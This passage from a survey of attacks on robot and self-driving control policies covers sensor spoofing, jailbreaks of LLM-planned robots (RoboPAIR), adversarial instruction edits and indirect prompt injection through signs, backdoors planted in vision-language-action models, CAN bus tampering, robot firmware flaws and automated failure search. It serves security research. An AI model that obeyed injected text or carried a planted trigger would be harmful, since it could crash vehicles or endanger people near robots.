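| Blurred frames | TransFuser | InterFuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36.00 | 70.00 |
| Every 4th | 18.00 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

TransFuser finished the route with every 11th frame blurred, or about two frames a second, but it collided twice, so it scored 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. It collided eleven times and ran three red lights when every frame was blurred. InterFuser left its lane and got stuck after 9% of the route.

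InterFuser scored 74.24 without an attack because it drove slowly and ran out of time before the end. With every 11th frame blurred, it finished but ran a red light. Its score barely changed, although its driving had become more dangerous.

Sahu and colleagues appear to have run each setting once, and CARLA's traffic is partly random, so small differences between scores mean little. Their electromagnetic interference tests show how erratic single runs can be. Under strong interference, InterFuser scored 12.6 when every fourth frame was affected and 100, well above its normal score, when every 11th was. The collapse under continuous blur is more convincing because it was so large and affected both agents.

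The paper also proposes a detector that compares three overlapping camera views and two successive frames. It classifies the images as normal or as one of three attacks: blur, interference, or false objects added digitally. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample. The test samples came from a different route than the training samples but used the same simulator and attacks. A simpler method that was not trained on the attacks detected the blur but could not separate the other two from normal images.

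Sahu and colleagues assumed the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They also didn't connect it to the driving agents, so it isn't known whether its alarm would come early enough to prevent a crash.

### Lidar: from ten false points to six thousand

A lidar fires a laser pulse and measures the time t until the reflection returns. The distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light, so a reflection after 100 nanoseconds means an object 15 metres away. If a stronger pulse from an attacker arrives after 50 nanoseconds, the lidar may record a point at 7.5 metres instead. The lidar assigns each point to the direction it is scanning at that moment, so the attacker can change only the distance. To create a recognisable shape, the attacker must time the pulses precisely, because an error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres.

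Enough false points can make an object detector find a car that isn't there, causing the vehicle to brake. If the attacker moves the points away from a real car, the detector may miss it, and the vehicle drives on.

*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) traces these attacks back to 2015. The first sent the lidar's own pulses back to it, so it could only create false objects farther away than the attacker and in the attacker's direction. From 2017, attackers predicted when the lidar would fire next, which let them place points closer to the car, though at first only about ten. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes an attack that used 200 points to try to fake a vehicle 5 to 8 metres ahead. A real car that close returns about 2,000 points, so the attack relied on a flaw in the detector. A later attack removed about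 4,000 points by making them appear so close that the lidar discarded them as errors.

Earlier studies tested nearly all of these attacks on one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato and colleagues examined nine lidar models, six of them newer designs. They confirmed that an attacker can inject a chosen shape on the VLP-16. With better equipment, they injected more than 6,000 points, enough to form the shape of a whole car without exploiting a flaw in the detector.

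The claim did not hold for the other lidars tested. The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points come in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random or send pulses in coded pairs (pulse fingerprinting), and an attacker cannot predict either. Manufacturers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

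Random timing scatters the points of a false car along the line of sight. Sato and colleagues modelled this for five object detectors trained on KITTI, a set of recorded drives. The injection attack succeeded in 80% to 100% of cases without random timing, but in only 16% to 34% on average with it. But the benefit depended on the training data. When trained on nuScenes instead, one detector, PointPillars, still found the false car every time, and it could detect a car from as few as ten points.

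Attackers could still remove objects from the data of newer lidars, but they needed a different method. Sato and colleagues fired pulses so often that one arrived during every measurement, which scattered the real points without requiring them to predict the lidar's timing. In one test, this hid five cars from a detector for more than ten seconds. The attack removed only 113 points from the Hesai XT32, a lidar with fingerprinting. An Ouster lidar lost 28 points, but only because the researchers had no laser of the right wavelength.

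### Attacks on a moving car

Those tests used a stationary lidar at most 10 metres from the attacker. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), built a roadside device that tracks a car's lidar from 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing 2 metres from the lane. The car carried a Livox Horizon, a newer lidar with random timing. Under attack at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. Without the attack, it found the pedestrian 76% to 100% of the time over the same range.

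They also developed a stronger attack that uses partial knowledge of the lidar's scanning pattern to overcome fingerprinting. In the laboratory, it removed 96% of the points from the XT32 and all the points from the Hesai AT128, another lidar with fingerprinting.

The road test with the AT128 was less conclusive. At 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian every time at 40 to 50 metres under attack, compared with 30% of the time without an attack. But at 20 to 30 metres, where the car would have to start braking, it missed the pedestrian 50% of the time with the attack and 51% without it.

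Finally, they attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable car. When the attack hid the car, the vehicle hit it at about 5 km/h. In another test, a false wall made the vehicle stop from 15 km/h and kept it stopped. Both tests used the older VLP-32c lidar and a detector that grouped nearby points by a fixed rule instead of with a learned network. The study thus demonstrates attacks involving fast cars, newer lidars and a self-driving vehicle in separate tests, but does not combine them in a high-speed crash.

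The device is expensive and works only on flat, straight roads, against a lidar at a known height. Removal attacks also leave a distinctive random scatter that Sato and colleagues think software could easily detect. The same team addresses detection in *From Lab to Road* (2025). *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference, instead of a laser, can disturb a lidar's receiver, internal monitoring sensors and beam steering, even though lidars undergo strict tests for such interference.

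### False satellite signals

A GPS receiver measures when signals from several satellites arrive and calculates its position from those times. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and most civilian receivers do not verify who sent them, so a nearby transmitter can replace them with false ones. If the false position is one metre to the right of the true one, a controller that follows a map will steer the car one metre too far left, even if the cameras and lidar are working correctly.

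Many self-driving cars therefore combine GPS with motion sensors and a second position estimate, which comes from matching lidar scans to a stored map. The combination usually gives more weight to the more certain source. For a lidar position x_L and a GPS position x_G, with standard deviations σ_L and σ_G, the combined estimate is

x = (x_L/σ_L² + x_G/σ_G²) / (1/σ_L² + 1/σ_G²)

Suppose the car is at 0 and a false GPS signal places it at 1 metre, with σ_G = 0.5 metres. If the lidar estimate is good, with σ_L = 0.1 metres, the combined position is off by only about 4 centimetres. On a stretch of road with few landmarks, σ_L might rise to 1 metre, and the error becomes 80 centimetres. The software often discards measurements that differ too much from its current estimate, so once that estimate has shifted towards the false GPS position, the software may reject the correct lidar position as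 an outlier.

*Drift with Devil* (Shen and colleagues, 2020) calls this weakness a take-over vulnerability. Its attack, FusionRipper, waits until the combined estimate is vulnerable and then exploits it. On recorded drives, it succeeded more than 97% of the time when the aim was to push the car off the road, and 91.3% when the aim was to push it into oncoming traffic. Finding effective settings took at most half a day. Because the drives were recordings, these rates describe errors in the calculated position, and no car left the road.

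Spoofing can also falsify the position a robot estimates from lidar. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) measures how vulnerable lidar map-matching is to spoofing and uses this measure to guide an attack. The paper demonstrates the attack on a real robot travelling a long distance.

### Whether several sensors protect each other

Using several kinds of sensors should make attacks harder, because an attacker would have to send consistent false signals to all of them at once. The lidar device described above, for example, can track only one lidar at a time. Hiding an obstacle from a camera as well would take separate equipment.

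An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor. FusionRipper falsified only the GPS signal, and the attack worked because of how the system weighted GPS against its other sensors. Vehicles driven by TransFuser and InterFuser crashed during the blur attack even though their lidar data was intact. The training images were presumably almost all clear, so the networks had few examples from which to learn to rely on lidar when the cameras failed.

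Sato and colleagues also consider sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence, citing known attacks on cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Their experiments did not test this. Their self-driving vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone, so its crash into the inflatable car doesn't show what would have happened if it had also used a camera.

Comparing sensors may protect a car better than merging their data into one estimate. *Drift with Devil* proposes using camera-based lane detection as a fail-safe. If the calculated position is in the middle of the lane but the camera shows the car crossing a lane marking, one of them must be wrong, and an attacker who controls only the GPS signal cannot hide the conflict. The comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so the car also needs a response that is reasonably safe in either case, such as slowing down.

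## Attacks through instructions, training data and software

An attacker can change the instruction a policy receives, the data it learns from, or the software that connects it to the motors, all without tampering with the sensors. Comparing sensors does not help against these attacks because every sensor reading is correct.

### Jailbreaks and adversarial text

Some robots use a large language model as a planner. A user makes a request in ordinary language, the model turns it into steps such as "walk forward two metres", and conventional software carries them out. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and often also give them written rules, called a system prompt. An attacker who wants the robot to do harm has to word the request so that the model complies anyway, which is known as jailbreaking.

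*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) presents RoboPAIR, an automated method for finding prompts that get robots to follow requests they would otherwise refuse. One target was the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog with a voice assistant. The Go2 generally refused direct requests to enter a forbidden zone, but simple jailbreak templates often got it to comply. To test RoboPAIR, the researchers first found prompts that worked on an OpenAI model given the Go2's system prompt, then spoke them to the robot through its phone app. The OpenAI model served as a surrogate, like the models attackers use to compute adversarial patches.

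After a successful jailbreak, the robot's words still match its actions. Both the request and the plan describe something harmful, so a person or filter could catch the attack by reading either one. A vision-language-action (VLA) model usually has no refusals to get around, and it outputs a list of numbers that nobody can read as a plan. An attacker can therefore search for text that makes the model output the wrong numbers, regardless of what the text means to a reader.

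In 2025, Jones, Robey and colleagues added a string to the end of OpenVLA's instruction that made the model produce a chosen low-level action, according to the summary in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026). They used the model's gradients to find the string. Text cannot change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the gradients only indicate which substitutions are worth trying. The string kept working over many control steps while the camera images changed. Strings found this way often look like gibberish, so a filter for harmful requests may miss them, but a person reading the instruction would probably notice them.

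### Small edits that change the task

Puthumanaillam and colleagues looked for less noticeable edits that make the robot complete a different task. In one example, misspelling "stove" as "staove" in "put the bowl on the stove" makes the robot put the bowl on a plate instead. The attacker may change only the instruction, and only once, before the robot starts. The edited text must still read as the original command and cannot mention the attacker's target.

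The search for such edits runs candidates on the policy and compares the policy's actions with those it would take if openly asked to do the attacker's task. An edit that changes the first movement also changes every later image, so the search cannot rely on recorded images alone and adds the images from each run to its data, as DAgger does.

Errors compound for this attacker just as they do for a cloned policy. Let ε_k be the mismatch between the two actions at the k-th of K inferences, counting from 0. The robot's final state then differs from the one the attacker wants by at most

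L × (αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + ε_{K−1})

where L limits how strongly an action affects the state and α limits how much a deviation grows between inferences. With K = 20 and α = 1.1, the first mismatch counts about six times as much as the last. The attack is certain to work if the total stays within the attacker's margin, such as how far off-centre a bowl can land and still be on the plate.

The tests covered nine VLAs in LIBERO and used only episodes in which the model completed the original task when asked normally and the attacker's task when asked openly. An edit counted only if the robot completed the attacker's task and failed the original one. The search found such an edit in 82.8% of these episodes for VLA-0, the most resistant model, and in 97.5% for π0.5. The edits changed 3.4 characters on average. On a real SO-100 arm, small edits also caused the success rate on the original task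 to collapse.

For π0.5, the effect was traced to the misspelled destination. After the network's internal values for that word were replaced with those for the correct spelling, its first actions no longer resembled the attacker's task. Making the same replacement for "put" or "bowl" made little difference.

These results are hard to reconcile with the test by Fei and colleagues in which models asked for a different item usually carried out the original task. Puthumanaillam and colleagues report that OpenVLA-OFT, when openly asked to do the attacker's tasks, completed 94.8% of them on average across all four task groups. If they chose tasks that the model had practised in the same scene, that would explain the result for the Goal tasks, which share one scene, but it would less easily explain the results for the other three groups.

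The high rates also depend on trying many edits from one fixed starting state. The search counts a success if any edit works there, so the rates measure how often a harmful edit exists. An attacker who cannot practise in the victim's exact scene would probably do worse. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to make small edits based only on how the robot behaved. These edits lowered the success of six VLAs on LIBERO by 20.6% on average. Versions trained for other aims made action sequences 55% longer and increased violations such as collisions and excessive force by 33%.

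Correcting the text before it reaches the policy can undo many edits. The table shows Puthumanaillam and colleagues' results for π0.5 on the Goal tasks.

| Correction | Normal success retained | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.1% |
| Standardise special characters | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Standardise spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
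| Replace with the nearest known task | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The last method works best because the policy only receives sentences from a fixed list. But it rules out free-form instructions, which are a main reason for using a VLA. An attacker who knew about the spelling correction could search for edits that it doesn't fix.

### Signs that act as commands

An attacker who cannot change the instruction may still be able to put text in front of the camera. Large vision-language models can read text in images and may treat words in the scene as instructions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

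In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to attack systems for emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and aerial object tracking, all built on such models. They chose the signs' wording by automated search and included a real robotic vehicle in their tests. They report that the signs consistently outperformed earlier attacks.

An adversarial patch exploits numerical weaknesses in a particular network, whereas a sign works through the meaning of its words, so the same sign could affect many models that read its language. People can also read the sign but may see no reason to remove it. Policies that ignore language might be unaffected, so the risk could grow as policies get better at reading.

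### Corrupted text in driving models

Some recent driving models write a short explanation, such as "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", before they output a path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tests two of these models, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, against an attacker with only black-box access. The attacks corrupt the text input with changed capitals, scrambled words and typing errors, and leave the camera images unchanged.

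Another language model compared the explanations with and without corruption and scored changes in the object mentioned, that object's relation to the car, the implied risk and the planned action. For the path, an attack on recorded data counted as a success if it raised the average error by more than a metre. The attacker had up to 100 tries in each of 195 recorded scenes.

The attacks changed parts of Alpamayo 1's explanation in 76.5% to 88.9% of scenes, but changed its path in only 33.6%. For Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained further with reinforcement learning, they changed parts of the explanation in 43% to 63% of scenes and the path in 11.5%. Changes in the explanation correlated only weakly with changes in the path, so a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the path is safe.

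Openly malicious instructions had little effect when spelled correctly. Alpamayo 1's average path error was 0.93 m with the neutral text and between 0.84 and 0.88 m with the malicious instructions. The model was apparently more sensitive to the spelling of the text than to its meaning.

The closed-loop tests used 50 scenes in the AlpaSim simulator and applied one corruption at each inference, chosen at random rather than by a search. An attack on the path counted as successful if, over some stretch of consecutive steps, the car was on average much farther from its reference path than in a run without corruption. Attacks succeeded in 72% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. Successful attacks added about three or four collisions for Alpamayo 1. The effect on other failures was mixed, partly because Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack.

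Some of these successes may be due to chance. Two clean runs in the simulator can differ, and the test counts an attack as successful if the corrupted run did worse for a long enough stretch. Comparing pairs of clean runs would show how often such stretches occur without an attack.

One defence, a set of fixed rules that corrected spelling, capitals and punctuation, reduced how often attacks changed the explanation as a whole from 83.6% to 42.8%. The corrected text should be nearly the same every time, so either the rules left many errors or the explanations vary considerably on their own.

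Corrupted text can also slow the model down. In 24.8% of recorded scenes, the attacker found a corruption that at least doubled the length of Alpamayo 1's explanation, and inference time rose roughly in line with length. The car then acts on older images, as it would if its commands were delayed.

An attacker would probably need access to the car's software to corrupt the model's default prompt. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands as text, and corrupting those changed the path about as often, in 12.4% of recorded scenes. Shortening the text from the usual 29 tokens (words or parts of words) to 12 reduced the success rate for changing Alpamayo 1's path from 33.6% to 15.4%.

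### Backdoors in trained policies

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to a policy during training. The policy works normally until a trigger appears, such as a particular object, and then fails or does what the attacker chose. Like the braking network that learned to rely on a dashboard light, the policy has learned a misleading cue, but here someone planted it deliberately.

*BadVLA* (2025) assumes the attacker has white-box access and controls the model's training, as a company that trains models for customers would. The attacker first trains the image-processing part to produce very different features when the trigger is in view, while keeping its features for other images the same. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest of the network on clean data. The rest never learns to act on the triggered features, so the robot starts moving normally but gradually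 goes off course.

With a red mug as the trigger, the altered OpenVLA models succeeded in 95% to 100% of episodes without the mug, but when it was present they succeeded in 5% of Object tasks and none of the others. Unaltered models succeeded in at least 93.3% of episodes with the same mug in view, so the mug alone did not cause the failures. Compressing the images or adding noise did not remove the backdoor.

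*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a later attack that poisons only 1% of the training data to make the robot carry out a different, multi-step task. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed the attacker's task in 86.4% of triggered episodes and its normal task in 95.2% of clean ones. LIBERO has 500 demonstrations for the Spatial tasks, so 1% could be as few as five recordings. This is a concern for datasets that combine recordings from many laboratories. But the attack also optimises the trigger's texture, position and size, so an attacker who can only add a few recordings to a dataset might succeed less often.

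Users often train a downloaded model further on their own recordings, which could erase a backdoor. *BadVLA* reports that its backdoor survives this. After further training on other LIBERO task groups, the attack still scored between 71.2% and 100% on a measure that combines how often the robot fails with the trigger present and how often it succeeds without it. The trigger still made the robot fail almost every time, and the lower scores came from fewer successes without the trigger.

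*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) contradicts this, reporting an attack success rate of only 31.7% for *BadVLA* on LIBERO after further training on clean data, compared with 95.3% for its own method, which hides the backdoor in parts of the network that further training barely changes. On real robots, the rates were 36.6% and 79.8%. The two papers' experiments may have differed in which parts of the network were retrained or which models were used at the start, and each paper evaluated its own method with its own tests. It is therefore unclear how well *BadVLA*'s backdoor survives, but the newer results suggest that users cannot rely on further training to remove a backdoor.

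Ordinary success rates cannot reveal a backdoor because the test scenes almost never contain the trigger. If the trigger appeared by chance in one of every 10,000 trials, a tester who ran 1,000 trials would have a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Even if it did appear, the single failure would look like any other. Performance without the trigger gives little warning either. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, models with the backdoor succeeded in 95.0% of tasks without the trigger and standard models in 96.4%, a difference that could easily come from ordinary variation in training.

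### False messages and altered commands

The sensors, computers and motor controllers in a robot or car exchange messages over an internal network. Many cars use a CAN bus (controller area network), on which ordinary messages carry no proof of who sent them. An intruder who can send messages on this network can interfere at any point in the control cycle.

An intruder who sends false sensor messages can achieve the same effect as spoofing without a laser or transmitter. The intruder can also make the false camera, lidar and GPS data agree, so that comparing them does not expose the attack. Another option is to delay messages, and the intruder can time the delays for when the robot grasps something or the car changes lanes.

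An intruder can also alter the commands after the policy has computed them. Wu, Zhou and colleagues studied this in CARLA in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*. The attacker could add a limited amount to the steering command but could not change the accelerator or brakes. It was trained with reinforcement learning to wait until the car was overtaking and then steer it into the side of another vehicle.

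At each step of a tenth of a second, the steering position s_t depends on the driving agent's command v_t, the attacker's addition d_t and the previous position:

s_t = (1 − β)(v_t + d_t) + βs_{t−1}

Here β is the share of the previous position that carries over. If the attacker keeps d at 0.5 and the agent does not react, the steering eventually shifts by 0.5, which is half its range to one side. The agent can cancel the shift by commanding 0.5 in the opposite direction, but only if it reacts before the cars touch.

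Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared CARLA's modular autopilot with an end-to-end agent trained by reinforcement learning. Most attacks succeeded once the average addition per step exceeded about 0.5 for the end-to-end agent and about 0.6 for the autopilot. Successful attacks took 0.87 seconds on average against the end-to-end agent and 1.14 seconds against the autopilot. Both averages are shorter than the 1.25 seconds that the researchers cite as the best human reaction time in complex traffic, so a human driver could not be expected to intervene in time.

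They attribute the autopilot's advantage to its feedback controller, which measures how far the car is from the planned path and corrects the steering at every step. The end-to-end agent had learned to balance accuracy against speed and other goals. End-to-end networks that leave the steering to a conventional controller might share the autopilot's advantage. The difference between the thresholds is also small, and all the tests used one stretch of motorway and one agent of each kind.

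These attacks require some access to the car. Wu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker could tamper with messages on the CAN bus or install a device during maintenance that disturbs the steering signal electromagnetically. The attack also needs its own camera or motion sensor for timing. The camera version worked better, but a motion sensor is easier to hide.

### Security flaws in robots on sale

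An intruder who takes over a robot's main computer does not need such a device. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. According to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*, the first, CVE-2026-76639, requires access to a network the robot is on. The second, CVE-2026-76640, requires the attacker to be within Bluetooth range but needs no prior pairing.

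The first flaw is a path traversal, which lets a request reach files or programs it should not. The second involves a buffer overflow, in which excess data overwrites a program's memory. Either can give an attacker full control of the computer that runs the camera, speaker and motors, as *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Хакер, explains. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also showed that a compromised robot could automatically attack another nearby, though he tested this with only two robots in the same room.

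In July 2026, Unitree fixed a related fault in its cloud service that had let attackers obtain the key needed for the Bluetooth attack. An attacker now needs access to the account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. According to Хакер, Laflamme says Unitree has prepared patches for most of the problems he found. But The Hacker News reported in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) that nobody had verified which firmware versions contain the fixes. Whether other Unitree models have the same flaws was also unconfirmed.

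TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a similar 2026 flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs Universal Robots' factory arms. An attacker on the same network could take full control of the arm's controller without logging in if a particular remote-control service was switched on. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1, and there were no known attacks when it became public.

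Attackers can exploit most known robot flaws without touching the machine, according to a new database described in *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). That share depends on where researchers have looked for flaws, and it does not measure how many robots are exposed or how often anyone attacks them.

A robust policy offers no protection once an intruder commands the motors. In the steering attacks, the driving agent still supplied part of each command and could counteract the attack. An intruder with full control can replace the whole command, so the motors no longer receive the policy's output π(o). The intruder may also be able to copy the policy's parameters and use this white-box access to design patches against other robots that run the same model. To stop the robot, its owner needs something the compromised computer cannot override, such as an emergency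 switch that cuts power to the motors.

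## Automated search for failures

A fixed list of disturbances, such as the 22 perturbations in LIBERO-MOR, includes only those its designers thought of, usually applied one at a time and at a few strengths. Some failures require several changes at once, or a disturbance at a particular moment, like the well-timed pushes that made four-legged robots fall. Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten conditions with five settings each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, which would take more than 18 years to test at one minute per run.

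Falsification is an automated search for conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. Testers normally run it in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage, so the reliability of its findings depends on how accurately the simulator models the real system.

### The margin of a requirement

Let x be the disturbances in one test, such as how hard another car brakes. The tester turns a requirement into a number ρ(x), called its margin, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't. The tester then searches for a permitted x with ρ(x) < 0.

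Suppose a car must always stay at least two metres behind the car ahead. If g(t) is the gap in metres at time t, the margin is the smallest gap minus two metres:

ρ(x) = min g(t) − 2, over all times t in the run.

Both cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 m apart. The car ahead brakes at b m/s² until it stops. The car under test reacts after r seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The disturbances are x = (b, r). If b is at least 6, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped, so the smallest gap is

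20 + 20²/(2b) − 20r − 20²/(2 × 6).

A simple search might make these four runs:

| Run | Braking of the car ahead, b | Reaction delay, r | Smallest gap | Margin, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10.0 m | 8.0 m |
| 2 | 7 m/s² | 0.5 s | 5.2 m | 3.2 m |
| 3 | 7 m/s² | 0.6 s | 3.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 4 | 7 m/s² | 0.7 s | 1.2 m | −0.8 m |

Harder braking reduced the margin in the second run, so the search kept that change and tried longer delays until a run violated the requirement. The first three runs all passed, so pass-or-fail results alone would have given the search no direction.

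### Random, grid and model-guided search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each disturbance. The number of runs multiplies with every disturbance added, and the search misses failures that lie between the grid points. Random search picks each x independently, so the number of runs it needs depends on how rare failures are. If one permitted x in 10,000 causes a failure, random search needs 10,000 runs on average to find the first one. Neither method uses the margins it has already measured to choose the next x.

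Bayesian optimisation does use them. After each run it fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the margins measured so far. For any untested x, the model gives a predicted margin μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). The next run uses the x with the lowest value of

μ(x) − κσ(x)

where κ sets how strongly the search favours unexplored conditions. With κ = 2, a candidate with a predicted margin of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 2, while one with a prediction of 4 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 0. The search runs the second candidate, because its true margin could well be below that of the first. It then refits the model and repeats the process until it finds a failure or runs out of time.

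This works well when each simulation is slow and x contains only a handful of numbers, but less well when the disturbance can change at every step. For example, if a pedestrian's movements and measurement errors take six numbers per step, a simulation of 100 steps has 600 numbers to choose.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains an agent to choose the disturbances one step at a time. The agent looks for the most likely sequence that ends in a failure, which *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes as

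maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t being in E.

Here s is the state of the simulation, a is the disturbance the agent chooses, and E is the set of failure states, such as collisions.

Researchers first used the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their agent controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how wrongly the car measures their positions and speeds. It receives this reward:

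- 0 when a collision occurs
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and nearest pedestrian) if the run ends without a collision
- −log(1 + M) at every other step

The large penalty makes any collision score better than none. Like a margin, the distance term measures how close a failed attempt came to a collision, which gives the agent something to improve on. The last term keeps the disturbances plausible. M, the Mahalanobis distance, measures in standard deviations how far a disturbance lies from the expected one. A disturbance two standard deviations out incurs a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.1, and one that matches expectations incurs none. The agent therefore maximises its reward by causing a collision with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

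The last term only approximates probability. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, as Koren and colleagues assume, four steps at one standard deviation are far more likely than one step at four and three at zero. The penalty is 4 × log 2 ≈ 2.8 for the four small disturbances and log 5 ≈ 1.6 for the single large one, so the less likely sequence can receive a higher reward.

Koren and colleagues compared an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning with Monte Carlo tree search, which records the sequences it has tried as a tree and explores the promising branches further. Both methods found collisions in all three scenarios, and the trained agent's collisions had higher rewards. They state that the trained agent needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but their figures support this in only two scenarios. In the third, the agent used 800,000 steps and tree search used 1.85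 million. Each tree-search figure is the average number of steps over 100 runs, multiplied by 100 to allow for repeated attempts. A single tree-search run in the third scenario needed only about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the trained agent used.

In that scenario, the pedestrian starts farther from the road and walks into the car's path with almost no disturbance. The car's hand-written driving rule ignores pedestrians until they step onto the road, leaving too little time to brake. Koren and colleagues suggest having it also consider pedestrians beyond the kerb.

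### Implausible and unavoidable failures

In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it. The car's designers learn little from such collisions, and critics object that automated searches produce many of them. A likelihood term helps only if the model behind it is realistic. Koren and colleagues modelled pedestrians as likely to hold their course whatever the car does, so a pedestrian who walks steadily into a car counts as quite ordinary.

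Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, addressed this by counting a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly beforehand. They judged this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that includes a minimum following distance. Leaving out any acceleration during the reaction time, that distance is

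d = v₁r + v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, r its reaction time and b₁ the braking it can be relied on to apply. The speed of the car ahead is v₂, and b₂ is the hardest it could brake. In the two-car example, with r = 0.7 and a car ahead that could brake at 8 m/s², d is 14 + 33.3 − 25 = 22.3 m. The car under test was following at 20 m, which is too close.

The car was not at fault in most of the collisions the search found with the original reward. With the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, a pedestrian stepped out in front of the car and sensor noise kept the car from stopping.

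A second problem is that the search can keep finding the same kind of failure. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures from the original search involved a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. Corso and colleagues then rewarded the agent for finding failures whose paths differed from earlier ones. This search found 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the first car didn't brake enough for a pedestrian, and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. Most of the failures were therefore still ones that the car could not have prevented. Corso and colleagues tested the two changes to the reward separately and left combining them to future work.

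A driver who is not to blame for a crash may still be able to prevent it. A solvability check repeats the same disturbance with different actions by the car to test whether the failure was avoidable. In the fourth run of the two-car example, braking at 7 m/s² instead of 6 would have left a gap of 6 m, so the failure was avoidable if the tyres and brakes allowed the harder braking.

The check can count unforeseeable crashes as avoidable if the substitute driver knows what is about to happen. If that driver brakes before a hidden pedestrian appears, the crash was physically avoidable, but a driver without that knowledge might not have foreseen it. The rule-based driver in Fail2Drive has this limitation because it reads the simulator's data.

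### Choosing dangerous faults with DriveFI

The same kind of search can look for dangerous hardware and software faults. Fault injection means deliberately corrupting a value inside a system to see what happens. Most single errors in a self-driving car do no harm, because new sensor data replaces the wrong value a fraction of a second later and the car usually has room to recover. An error is dangerous only if it occurs when the car has too little room.

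Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, built DriveFI to find those moments in two modular driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. Its margin is

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is the distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. DriveFI looks for faults that turn a positive δ into a zero or negative one. In one example, a car on a motorway had a margin of 20 m until another vehicle changed lanes in front of it and cut the margin to 2 m. DriveFI then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashed.

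Simulating every fault at every moment would take too long, so DriveFI first predicts the effects with a Bayesian network. The network represents the driving system as a set of linked variables, such as the throttle command, each with a probability distribution that depends on the variables feeding into it. Jha and colleagues estimated these distributions from normal runs and runs with random faults. To assess a fault, DriveFI fixes one variable at a wrong value, calculates the car's most likely speed and direction one step later, and works out the new stopping distance. It simulates only the faults for which the predicted margin is zero or negative.

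In three urban scenarios with Apollo, DriveFI selected 561 faults in less than four hours. When Jha and colleagues simulated them, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, and 95% of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. The hazards came from only 68 of the 7,200 moments considered, typically when the car first registered a pedestrian, began to brake, or was turning with no vehicle ahead to follow. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards.

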